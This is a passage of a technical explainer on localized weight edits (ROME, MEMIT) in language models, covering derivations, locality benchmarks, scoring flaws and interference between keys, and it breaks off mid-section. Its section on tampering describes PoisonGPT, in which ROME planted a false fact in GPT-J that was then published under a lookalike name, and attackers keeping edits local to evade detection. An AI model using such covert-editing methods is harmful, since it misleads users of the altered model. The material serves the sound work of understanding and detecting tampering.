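# Side effects of localized weight edits: what they show about superposition and about detecting tampering

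## What is a localized weight edit, and when does it count as local?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts using a huge body of text. The weights come to store facts as well as grammar. For example, given "The Space Needle is located in the city of", OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 continues with "Seattle". Nobody enters these facts individually or can simply look them up in the weights, so they are hard to correct when they are wrong or out of date. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that still completes "The chancellor of Germany is" with Olaf Scholz after Friedrich Merz has taken office.

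A localized weight edit changes a small, chosen part of a model's weights, sometimes a single matrix, in order to alter one fact or behaviour and nothing else. Researchers call this model editing or knowledge editing. It is much cheaper than retraining a large model to change one fact. Good methods change the chosen fact almost every time, but it is much less clear whether they leave everything else unchanged.

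Researchers who study model editing write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and relation but changes the object, for example by replacing Paris with Rome. To check which object a model gives, researchers turn the subject and relation into a prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "Paris" and "Rome" as the next word.

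### The MLP layer as a key-value store

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer carries a vector, the hidden state, for each token of the text and passes it up through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. Every layer adds two things to each hidden state. Its attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer) works on each token's vector separately, in two steps:

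k = σ(W_in x)

m = W k

Here x is the rescaled hidden state. The first matrix, W_in, maps x to a wider vector, typically four times as wide, as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes. The function σ then suppresses most negative entries. The result, k, contains one activation for each of the layer's neurons. The output matrix W maps k back to the original width, and the layer adds the product, m, to the hidden state.

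Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the MLP as a memory. MLPs hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, but their role had been little studied. In this reading, each neuron is one memory cell. Its row of the first matrix detects a pattern in the input, and its column of W pushes the output towards certain next words. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and had graduate students look for patterns in the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Some were shallow (text ending in "substitutes") and some concerned meaning (text about television shows). But a typical input activated hundreds of a layer's 4,096 neurons at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of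 every single neuron in it. The layer's output therefore combines the contributions of many neurons, and a fact need not be stored in any one of them.

The editing method at the centre of this literature therefore drops the neuron-by-neuron reading. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat the whole vector k as one key and the whole output as one value, so that W is a store which returns a value for a key:

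W k = v

The idea goes back to work on linear associative memory from 1972. If the columns of a matrix K are the keys and the columns of V are their values, the best W minimizes the squared error between WK and V. When there are more keys than dimensions in the key vector, W generally cannot map every key exactly to its value, so its outputs are a compromise across the keys.

Meng and colleagues take the key for a fact from the neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name, such as "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower". In a model of this kind, activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the words "is located in", which come later, can't affect the key. The key therefore represents the subject, not the relation. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, tested this on Meta's Llama 3 8B and found that a subject's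 activations at the edited layer hardly changed across different prompt templates. The value returned for "Eiffel Tower" therefore has to serve every question about the tower, including its city, height and builder, and later attention layers pick out whatever the prompt asks for. Editing the city overwrites a vector that these other facts share.

### ROME, step by step

Meng and colleagues' method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), begins by choosing a layer. To do this, they devised causal tracing, which runs the model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they record every hidden state. In the second, they add random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle". In the third, they keep the same noise but restore the hidden state from the first run at one chosen token and layer. If the probability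 of "Seattle" recovers, that state carries information the answer depends on.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring one hidden state, at the last subject token in layer 15, brought back 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the loss. Meng and colleagues then measured the effects of MLPs and attention separately, restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time because restoring single ones did almost nothing. At the last subject token, the MLPs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. They chose to edit layer 18 because it is in the middle of the band where the MLP effect is strongest. The evidence supports a band of layers, and the choice of one layer within it is partly convenience. Whether tracing finds where a fact is stored is a separate question, and *Does Localization Inform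 Editing?* (2023) found tracing a poor guide to which layer is best to edit.

ROME next computes the key, k∗. The activations at "Tower" vary somewhat with the text before the subject, so ROME averages them over 20 short random texts placed in front of it. Without this averaging, the method's overall score on its main test falls from 89.2 to 86.1.

ROME finds the new value, v∗, by optimisation, since nobody knows in advance which vector means "in Rome". It keeps all the weights fixed, treats the MLP's output at the last subject token as a free vector, and adjusts that vector by gradient descent until the model completes the prompt with "Rome". A second term in the objective penalises any change in how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a". Without such a constraint, the search could find a vector that yields "Rome" by making the model represent the tower as something else, which Meng and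 colleagues call essence drift.

What remains is to write the pair into W. ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that returns v∗ for k∗ exactly, and that subject to this disturbs the old pairs as little as possible:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk∗ = v∗

This is a textbook problem, least squares with one constraint. If W was the best fit to the old pairs, then WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier Λ (here a vector) gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ for the new matrix. Subtract the first equation from the second, write C for KKᵀ, and the old values V drop out: (Ŵ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ. Choosing Λ so that the constraint holds gives the edit:

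ΔW = (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The edit adds the column vector v∗ − Wk∗, which is the gap between the desired value and the value W now returns for k∗. The row vector (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ acts as a detector whose product with an incoming key sets how much of the gap to add. The denominator is a single number that scales the detector so that k∗ receives the gap exactly once. A matrix made of one column times one row has rank one, hence the name.

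C is the uncentred covariance of the keys, a table of how strongly each pair of neurons tends to be active together. The keys from training are unavailable, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 keys collected by running Wikipedia text through the model. Multiplying by C⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions that are common in ordinary text and increases the weight of whatever is unusual about the Eiffel Tower's key. Without this step, the detector would respond to many unrelated keys. The overall scale of C makes no difference because it cancels between the numerator and denominator.

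The edit satisfies the constraint on k∗ exactly, but it only minimizes the *total* squared error for everything else, and that minimum is usually above zero. Any other key k receives the same gap vector, multiplied by k∗ᵀC⁻¹k / k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, build their account of failed edits on this fraction, the interference coefficient. The formula does not force it to be zero for the Louvre. The edit is confined to one matrix in one of 48 layers, but it generally alters every entry in that matrix. It is called "localized" because of where the change is made, so whether its effects are also local has to be measured.

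Editing one fact took about two seconds on one workstation graphics card. Some edits made the whole model unusable. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) traced this problem to irregularities in ROME's implementation.

### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

ROME writes one fact at a time, and its damage adds up when someone applies it over and over. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts at once under the name MEMIT. The new keys now form a matrix K₁, and the gaps between wanted and current values form a matrix R. In place of a hard constraint, MEMIT minimises the error on old and new pairs together:

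ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is again the covariance of ordinary keys, this time multiplied by a number λ that sets how much the old associations weigh against the new ones. A typical value is 15,000. Unlike in ROME, the scale of C₀ affects the edit. For a single fact with key k, the formula is the same as ROME's except that the denominator is 1 + kᵀC₀⁻¹k instead of kᵀC₀⁻¹k, so MEMIT always delivers a little less than the full gap. The person doing the edit can raise λ to better protect the old associations, but the edit then delivers even less of the gap.

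MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, it uses layers 3 to 8. It first optimises a target for the hidden state of the subject's last token at the output of layer 8. Then it edits the MLPs in order from layer 3 up. The edit to layer 3 covers a sixth of the distance to the target, the edit to layer 4 covers a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 covers the rest. MEMIT runs the model again after each step, because changing one layer shifts the keys in all the layers above it.

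Both methods come from 2022, and Meng's teams tested them on models that are very small by today's standards, but they remain the standard objects of study. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (October 2026) still uses MEMIT to represent the whole family.

### Three standards of success

The MEMIT paper illustrates the usual tests with an edit that changes a model's answer for Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball. *Efficacy* is whether the model now prefers "baseball" when completing the sentence used for the edit. *Generalization* is whether it still does so when the question is reworded, as in "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" *Locality*, which many papers call specificity, is the degree to which everything outside the edit's scope stays the same. Here, the test is whether the model still says that similar subjects, such as Kobe Bryant, play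 basketball.

An editing method can easily pass any one of these tests and fail the others. Meng, Bau and colleagues compared ROME in GPT-2 XL with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the new sentence. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which each edited model ranked the desired answer above the competing one.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
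| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning teaches the model the new fact, but the model then applies it to most of the neighbours too. The cap protects the neighbours, but the edit then often fails when the prompt is reworded. ROME does well on the new fact, its rewordings and its neighbours, which is why it became the reference method, though its locality score is still a little below that of the unedited model.

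The locality score depends heavily on which subjects are tested. For an edit to a fact about the Eiffel Tower, the test uses other things located in Paris, such as the Louvre. Meng, Bau and colleagues chose these neighbours because they were the most likely to be affected. A test on random unrelated facts is far easier to pass.

### What ought to change when the Eiffel Tower moves

A deeper difficulty is deciding what falls within the edit's scope. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also place it in Italy. A model that places it in both Rome and France is inconsistent, and testing facts about the Louvre won't reveal this. The change from France to Italy is an *entailed change*, meaning one that follows logically from the edit and is therefore wanted. A change that doesn't follow from the edit, such as the Louvre also moving to Rome, is *spillover*.

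Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, made the first half of this precise. They treat the model's knowledge as a large set of triples and define an edit's ripple effect as all the triples that must be added, altered or deleted for the set to describe the world after the edit. Some edits have many such consequences. Moving the city of Rome to France, for example, would change the country of the Colosseum and the language Rome's residents speak. Their benchmark checks consequences up to two steps away. Applied to the tower, it would test whether the model now gives Italy as the country, whether it gives Rome for "the city of Gustave Eiffel's most famous tower", and whether the edit carries over to another name such as "la Tour Eiffel". It would also check that facts the move doesn't affect, such as the tower's height,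 are the same as before. Cohen and colleagues use "ripple effect" for changes the edit entails, but other authors use it for unwanted side effects, so it is safer to avoid the phrase.

The Eiffel Tower edit has been tried, and it failed when the prompt did not name the tower. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports experiments with ROME, mostly on GPT-2. When the prompt included "Eiffel Tower", the edited model wrote fluently about a tower across from St Peter's Basilica. When a prompt about Rome did not name the tower, the model wrote about the Colosseum, and a prompt about Paris still brought up the Eiffel Tower. The formula explains this well enough, because the edit responds to the subject's key, which is absent when the prompt does not name the subject. Meng, Bau and colleagues had already warned that the reverse statement of a fact needs a second edit.

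The same post also cites an example of spillover from a hackathon project that edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome. Given "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", the edited model answered "Rome".

One of the post's experiments shows that entailed changes can be hard to distinguish from spillover. The experiment edited what the model gives as the raw material of cheese. The probability of the correct answer, milk, fell for "cheese" and, to varying degrees, for the other cheeses tested, including cheddar, feta and gouda. Those further drops could count as entailed, since cheddar, for example, is a cheese. But edits to single varieties also affected the others, and a fact about feta entails nothing about gouda. The probability did not change for "fromage", even though it is the French word for cheese and so the clearest case of entailment. The edit seems to affect whatever lies near its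 key, whether or not the change is entailed. When an entailed change does occur, it may therefore result from the same closeness that causes spillover elsewhere.

Logic does not always determine what else should change after an edit. A single triple placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome does not specify which tower is now "the famous tower in Paris" or whether Gustave Eiffel worked in Italy. A commenter on the post observed that the task would be underspecified even for an ideal editor. Here, an edit counts as local to the extent that it causes no spillover. Failing to make entailed changes is a separate fault, so a perfectly local edit can still leave the model contradicting itself.

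### Edits as tampering

Locality matters for tampering as well as for correcting outdated facts, because anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and publish the result. Huynh and Hardouin demonstrated this in *PoisonGPT* by using ROME to give GPT-J a false answer about the first man on the moon, then uploading it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under a name one letter short of the original developer's. The edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by 0.1%, but ToxiGen tests for toxic language, so a false claim about the moon was unlikely to affect the score. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that editing attracts malicious users because it takes few resources, is widely available and is hard to notice, and that model hubs let altered models circulate without verification. The attacker described in *Benchmarking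 Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) tries to preserve the model's performance on unrelated questions to stay hidden. Such an attacker wants the edit to be local, as an honest editor would, and any remaining spillover could help an inspector detect it.

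## How is spillover measured, and how large is it?

To measure spillover, a researcher edits a model, asks it questions that the edit should not affect, and counts how many answers got worse. The result depends on which questions the researcher asks and how they score the answers. ROME edits to GPT-2 XL look harmless on one standard set of questions, but on another the edited model gets wrong more than 60% of the questions it used to answer correctly.

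### Four sets of questions

zsRE (short for zero-shot relation extraction) began as a question-answering dataset. Researchers who adapted it for editing gave each record one unrelated question, drawn at random from the rest of the dataset. One record edits the year in which the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, entered service. Its locality question is when the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, ended. An edit about the tank is very unlikely to disturb the strike in particular, so the question can only detect general damage, and it is poor even at that. Unedited GPT-2 XL gets 24.2% of these questions right, and the seven editors that Meng and colleagues tried all scored between 23.2% and 24.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning, which nearly halved the neighbour score in the previous section's table, lost a single point here. Meng and colleagues concluded that the score is not a sensitive measure of damage.

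Those neighbour scores come from their own dataset, CounterFact, which contains 21,919 false facts to write into a model, each with up to ten neighbour prompts. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. They found neighbours by searching Wikidata, a public database of fact triples, for other subjects with the same relation and original object. The Turkish Red Crescent, for example, is also headquartered in Ankara. The model passes if it gives "Ankara" a higher probability than "Glasgow" when completing "The headquarter of Turkish Red Crescent is located in". The test compares only those two words, so a model that now answers "Istanbul" can still pass.

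In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) made one change to this test, putting the edited statement before each neighbour prompt, and called the result CounterFact+. For an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the prompt states that new fact and then asks the model to complete "The native language of Montesquieu is". The idea came from cases like the Louvre edit described earlier, in which merely mentioning the Louvre led the model to place Barack Obama in Rome.

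RippleEdits, the benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, mostly tests whether a model also updates the facts that an edit entails, but two of its six criteria test locality. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. *Preservation* checks that the model still names his real sister, Tyka Nelson. *Relation specificity* checks that other facts about Prince, such as who his mother was, are unchanged. Cohen and colleagues kept only the edits that had worked and the questions the model had answered correctly before the edit, so the unedited model scores 100% by construction. The edited model generates up to 20 tokens and passes if the right name appears among them.

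The table compares the four tests on GPT-2 XL. The scoring differs between rows, so each score is best compared with the unedited model's score in the same row.

| Test questions | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | Capped fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random facts (zsRE) | 24.2 | 24.2 | – | 23.4 |
| Neighbours (CounterFact) | 78 | 76 | 77 | 71 |
| Neighbours, after the edited statement (CounterFact+) | 52 | 14 | 32 | 38 |
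| Same subject, other relations (RippleEdits) | 100 | 37.6 | 39.1 | – |

Adding one sentence to the prompt increases ROME's deficit from 2 points to 38, and from 4 to 30 on the larger GPT-J. Part of the drop in the edited model's score has nothing to do with editing, since the unedited model's score drops too, from 78 to 52. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest that this is because language models tend to repeat words they have just read. ROME beats capped fine-tuning on the plain neighbour prompts but loses to it on CounterFact+. Capped fine-tuning probably benefits from making weaker edits, which often fail when the question is reworded.

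CounterFact+ measures a different kind of spillover from CounterFact. On CounterFact's plain neighbour prompts, the edit can only affect the answer about Montesquieu if his key overlaps with Darrieux's. In CounterFact+, Darrieux's name is in the prompt, so the edited matrix returns its new value in full, and attention can carry "English" forward into the sentence about Montesquieu. A low score on CounterFact+ therefore shows that the new fact is too strong when its subject is mentioned, not that the two people's keys overlap.

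The RippleEdits figure is the most serious for ordinary use because it concerns other facts about the subject being corrected. The key-value account also predicts this result, since a subject's facts share one key. Newer models do somewhat better. On 100 edits to well-known subjects, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports relation specificity between 0.41 and 0.65 for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and *SUIT* (2025) reports 0.22 for MEMIT and up to 0.60 for later methods. The preservation scores are less informative because the benchmark has only about one preservation question for every two edits, and a model can pass by naming any one of the remaining correct answers. Every preservation score in the 2026 paper was 1.00.

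These tests provide little evidence about how an edit affects distant facts. Cohen and colleagues note that changing the capital of France should not affect the population of Poland, but that RippleEdits does not check this. There are too many such facts to test them all, and there is no automatic way to decide which ones an edit should affect.

### Rules as a test of entailed change

Cohen and colleagues wrote their logical rules by hand for 54 relations. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026), Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues automated this step. They collected triples about the subjects of existing edits, used the program AMIE3 to find regularities in them, and had a language model turn the resulting rules into questions. For example, if an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, the benchmark includes a question about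 her husband's nationality.

They then tested edited GPT-2 models on questions about the edited facts and about the supposed consequences, scoring answers by their word overlap with the expected ones. Capped fine-tuning on GPT-2 Large showed the largest gap, with 24.6% on the edited facts and 0.5% on the consequences. ROME on GPT-2 Medium scored 16.4% and 8.7%. Scores were very low even on the edited facts, which left little room for a gap. A third method, which changes a few selected neurons, scored higher on the consequences (14.3%) than on the edits themselves (1.3%). This suggests that a model can answer many of the generated questions without having learned the new fact.

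Another problem is that this benchmark would reward a change in the husband's nationality in the Hobson example, which is spillover by the definition used here. Married couples often share a citizenship, but one spouse's citizenship does not follow from the other's. Rules mined from data describe which facts tend to occur together, and a model's internal associations may well come from the same patterns. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that an edit spread because the facts were logically connected.

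### Scoring the answers

Even with the same questions, different ways of scoring give very different results. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, showed this in models whose knowledge they controlled completely. They invented 200 entities and 50 relations, wrote facts about them as three-token sentences, and trained small models with GPT-2's design until the models got about 99% of the facts right. They then edited the models with ROME. Facts about other subjects with the same relation survived at least 99% of the time. Facts about the edited subject fared much worse, to a degree that depended on the score. In one 12-layer model, the old object still had a higher probability than the edit's new object for 90% of these facts, but the model gave the old object as its answer for only 40%. For about half of the facts, then,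 the model answered with neither object, but a CounterFact-style comparison counts those facts as intact because the old object was still more probable than the new one.

Another common score relies on *teacher forcing*, in which the tester feeds in the correct answer and checks at each position whether the model would have predicted the next correct token. An early mistake therefore doesn't affect later predictions, as it would if the model were continuing from its own words. If the answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", a model that would have started with "Illinois" still gets credit for "Institute of Technology", because by then it has been shown "Massachusetts".

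In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct Llama 2's wrong answers, then tested the edited models like any other question-answering system. On average, 38.5% of the corrections worked, whereas earlier papers had reported about 96%. Teacher forcing explains only part of the difference. With an ordinary instruction in the prompt, switching from teacher forcing to free generation lowered ROME's success rate on Llama 3 from 93% to 85%. Letting the model generate until it stopped on its own caused a larger drop. Earlier tests had cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, so they missed any errors after that point. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st" but continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd". On a stricter measure of correctness, ROME scored 78% with the cut-off and 56% without it.

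Those figures measure whether the edit worked. Locality after a single edit fell much less under the realistic test. For ROME on Llama 3, it fell from 98% to 92% on random unrelated questions and from 93% to 85% on CounterFact's neighbours. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, average locality across all methods and models was only 21.3%. That average includes GRACE, which stores its edits outside the original weights and scored 100%. Without GRACE, the average is about 4%. Damage on this scale means that the model has stopped working, which is a different problem from one edit disturbing a few related facts.

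Some later work has acted on the criticism. For example, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core measure.

### Three faults of the answer key

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, argue that locality scores have a more basic problem than teacher forcing. Nearly all of them compare the edited model's answers with a human-written answer key, but locality depends on whether the model still behaves as it did before the edit, even if its original answers were wrong.

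They find three faults with using an answer key:

- **The model may never have known the answer.** If it was wrong before the edit, a wrong answer afterwards reveals nothing about the edit.
- **A question can have several good answers.** An exact match rejects "MIT" where the key has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".
- **Part of the score has nothing to do with the question.** "Institute of Technology" is a likely continuation of "Massachusetts" whatever someone has asked.

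To see how common these faults are, Liu and colleagues put 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions to an unedited Llama 3 8B. A second language model judged that only about 33% of the answers agreed with the key, and just 0.5% of those matched it word for word. The teacher-forced score, which is the share of correct tokens, was 40.6% on questions where the answer agreed with the key and 37.6% where it didn't. Because this score is nearly the same whether or not the model knows the answer, it can hardly show that an edit has destroyed the knowledge.

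CounterFact did better than zsRE but has the same faults. The model agreed with the answer key on 51% of the prompts. It preferred the correct object to the edit's new one on 97.6% of those prompts and on 81.2% of the rest. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), for example, still uses zsRE's locality score despite these problems.

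Liu and colleagues add that right-or-wrong scoring is too coarse, because an edit can shift a model's behaviour by any amount.

### Same answer, different probabilities

An invented example shows what such scoring can miss. Suppose a model has only three possible continuations for "The Louvre is located in the city of". Before someone edits what the model has stored about the Eiffel Tower, it gives Paris a probability of 0.9, Lyon 0.08 and Rome 0.02. After the edit, it gives Paris 0.5, Lyon 0.1 and Rome 0.4.

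| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer | Paris | Paris |
| Is Paris ahead of Rome? | yes | yes |
| Log-probability of Paris | −0.11 | −0.69 |
| Logit gap between Paris and Rome | 3.81 | 0.22 |
| KL divergence from the unedited model | 0 | 0.45 |

The first two measures are answer-level and show no change. The other three use the probabilities themselves. A logit is the raw score from which a model calculates a token's probability, and the gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence takes every possible next token w into account:

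KL = Σ P(w) log( P(w) / P∗(w) )

P is the unedited model's probability for the token, and P∗ is the edited model's. The sum is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as the difference between them increases.

The hidden change can matter in practice. A model that always picks its most probable token will still output "Paris", but chatbots usually sample from their probabilities. When sampling, this model would be wrong half the time after the edit, up from one time in ten before it. A second edit with a similar effect could easily make "Rome" the most probable answer. The cheese experiment described earlier used log-probabilities, so it could detect an effect on other cheeses even where "milk" remained the most probable token.

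Answer-level scores can also exaggerate spillover. If an edit changes a model's probabilities from 0.51 for Paris and 0.49 for Lyon to 0.49 for Paris and 0.51 for Lyon, the model's top answer changes, but the KL divergence is less than 0.001.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues proposed KL divergence as a locality measure in 2023, partly because an edit placing the Louvre in Rome also made related words such as "Vatican" more likely. Comparing only the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" misses this change. On GPT-J, putting the edited statement before the neighbour prompts made the divergence about five times as large for the ROME editing method, but only 1.6 times as large for capped fine-tuning.

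### Comparing the model with its former self

KL divergence has no upper limit, and it is hard to say whether a value of 0.45 is bad. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a second measure that runs from 0 to 100%. It takes the k tokens that the unedited model considers most likely to follow the question, does the same for the edited model, and reports what share of the tokens is on both lists:

overlap = |S_k ∩ S_k∗| / k

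In the Louvre example, the overlap is 100% for k = 1, because Paris ranks first both times. For k = 2 it is 50%, because Rome has replaced Lyon in second place. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and changing k makes it more or less strict.

To compare this with the older scores, they used MEMIT to write 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama 3 8B in one batch, and repeated the edit with different values of λ, which sets how strongly MEMIT protects old associations. The table shows the results on the neighbour prompts.

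| λ | Old object preferred (%) | KL divergence | Same top token (%) | Overlap in top 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 93.7 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| 15,000 (usual) | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 73.8 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 70.8 |

At the usual setting, the edit changes the model's most likely next token on 23% of the neighbour prompts, but the usual comparison score is only 1.6 points below the unedited model's, which would suggest almost no spillover. Weakening the protection ten-thousandfold moves that score by less than three points.

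The two kinds of measure give conflicting results on zsRE. At the usual setting, teacher-forced accuracy on the unrelated questions rose from 38.5% to 43.4%, even though the top token changed on 56% of them. The most extreme case was the editor RLEdit, which kept the same top token on fewer than 2% of the questions but lost only two points of teacher-forced accuracy.

The new measures also rank editing methods more consistently across datasets. Liu and colleagues ranked ten methods on both datasets and calculated how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement averaged 0.10 for the answer-key scores and was between 0.75 and 0.97 for KL divergence and top-k overlap. The methods' actual spillover may differ between datasets, but probably not enough to make their order almost random.

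The overlap figures may not directly measure lost knowledge. The match with λ is weaker evidence for the new measures than it looks, because λ penalises changes in the edited layers' outputs and the new measures record changes in the model's output, so we would expect them to move together. The measures also cover only the first token after the question, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. If a model used to begin its reply with "The" and now begins with "Hugo", its top token has changed, but it may still name the right actor.

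This probably explains some of the large zsRE figure. Exact matches with the answer key rose from 0.2% to 5.2% after the edits, which suggests that 2,000 edits with short answers had taught the model to reply more briefly. CounterFact's prompts mostly end where the object should come, so a new top token is more likely to mean a new answer. The 23% change on CounterFact is therefore the better measure of spillover, but it is the combined effect of 2,000 edits and is a poor guide to the effect of a single edit.

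## Why does rewriting one association move others?

Editing one fact changes others because the edited matrix applies the same linear map to every key, so the edit also changes the output for any key that overlaps with the edited one. ROME's formula gives the exact size of this change, which Hu and colleagues worked out for a single edit and then for a long series of edits.

### The interference coefficient

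Let k_e be the key of the edited subject, here the Eiffel Tower, and let δ stand for the gap v∗ − Wk_e. In this notation, the ROME edit derived earlier is

ΔW = δ (C⁻¹k_e)ᵀ / (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e)

Another subject, such as the Louvre, has the key k_j. Before the edit, the matrix returned Wk_j for it. Multiplying the edited matrix by the same key gives

(W + ΔW) k_j = Wk_j + p(k_e, k_j) δ

where p(k_e, k_j) = k_eᵀC⁻¹k_j / k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e

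The number p is the interference coefficient, which is 1 for the edited key itself. If p is 0.3 for the Louvre, the Louvre's value moves by 30% of δ. If p is 0, the value does not change, and if p is negative, the value moves in the opposite direction.

The edit moves every affected value along δ, so moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome pushes overlapping subjects either towards Rome or directly away from it. The coefficient p depends only on C and the two keys. The new object affects δ but not p. The Louvre's own value doesn't affect p either, so a fact that the model knows well has no extra protection at this stage. Other facts about the Eiffel Tower have almost the same key, so their coefficient is close to 1 and their values move by almost all of δ.

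When MEMIT writes a single fact, its larger denominator shrinks the changes to that fact and to its neighbours by the same proportion, so their ratio is still p.

### Whitened space

The C⁻¹ in the formula makes p hard to picture. Hu and colleagues remove it by splitting C⁻¹ into two equal factors and giving one to each key. With k̃ = C^(−1/2) k, the coefficient becomes an ordinary dot product divided by a squared length:

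p(k_e, k_j) = (k̃_e · k̃_j) / ‖k̃_e‖² = cos θ × ‖k̃_j‖ / ‖k̃_e‖

Here θ is the angle between the two rescaled keys. The rescaling is called whitening, and the space of rescaled keys is called whitened space. Hu and colleagues prove that the covariance of the whitened keys is the identity matrix, so the keys have the same variance in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated.

The angle between raw activations is a poor guide to spillover from a ROME edit, as an invented layer with two neurons shows. Suppose the first neuron's activation is typically about 10 and the second's about 1, and the two are uncorrelated, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The keys (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 because the first neuron dominates both. Whitening divides each activation by its typical size, which turns the keys into (1, 1) and (1, −1). These are at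 right angles, so p = 0 and an edit at one does not affect the other. Conversely, the raw keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but whitening turns them into (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), which point in nearly opposite directions, so p is −0.98.

Editing one fact has zero spillover only if its key is at right angles to every other key in whitened space. For this to be true of every possible edit, all the keys must be at right angles to each other, and a d-dimensional space has room for only d such directions. Hu and colleagues call any departure from this arrangement knowledge superposition.

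The formula also gives the typical size of p. If C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, then averaging p² over the same text gives

average of p² = k_eᵀC⁻¹ C C⁻¹k_e / (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e)² = 1 / ‖k̃_e‖²

So an edit disturbs everything else less when its key is more unusual, meaning that the key's whitened vector is longer. The average squared length of a whitened key equals the number of dimensions, which is 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. For an edit at a key of average length, the typical coefficient is about 1/√6,400, or 0.0125. But this is an average over all kinds of text, and closely related subjects can overlap far more.

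The coefficient is not symmetric, because it divides the dot product of the two keys by the squared length of the edited subject's key. In the first layer of GPT-2 Large, Hu and colleagues found p = 0.68 from Internet Explorer 6 to Internet Explorer 5, but 0.50 in the other direction. Editing version 6 would therefore move version 5 more than editing version 5 would move version 6. The ratio implies that version 5's whitened key is about 17% longer. In general, an edit affects another fact more when the edited fact's key is short and the other fact's key is long.

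### A worked example in two dimensions

In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix and the raw keys are already white. Assuming this loses no generality. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ROME update takes the same simple form for any C once both the weight matrix and the keys are in whitened coordinates.

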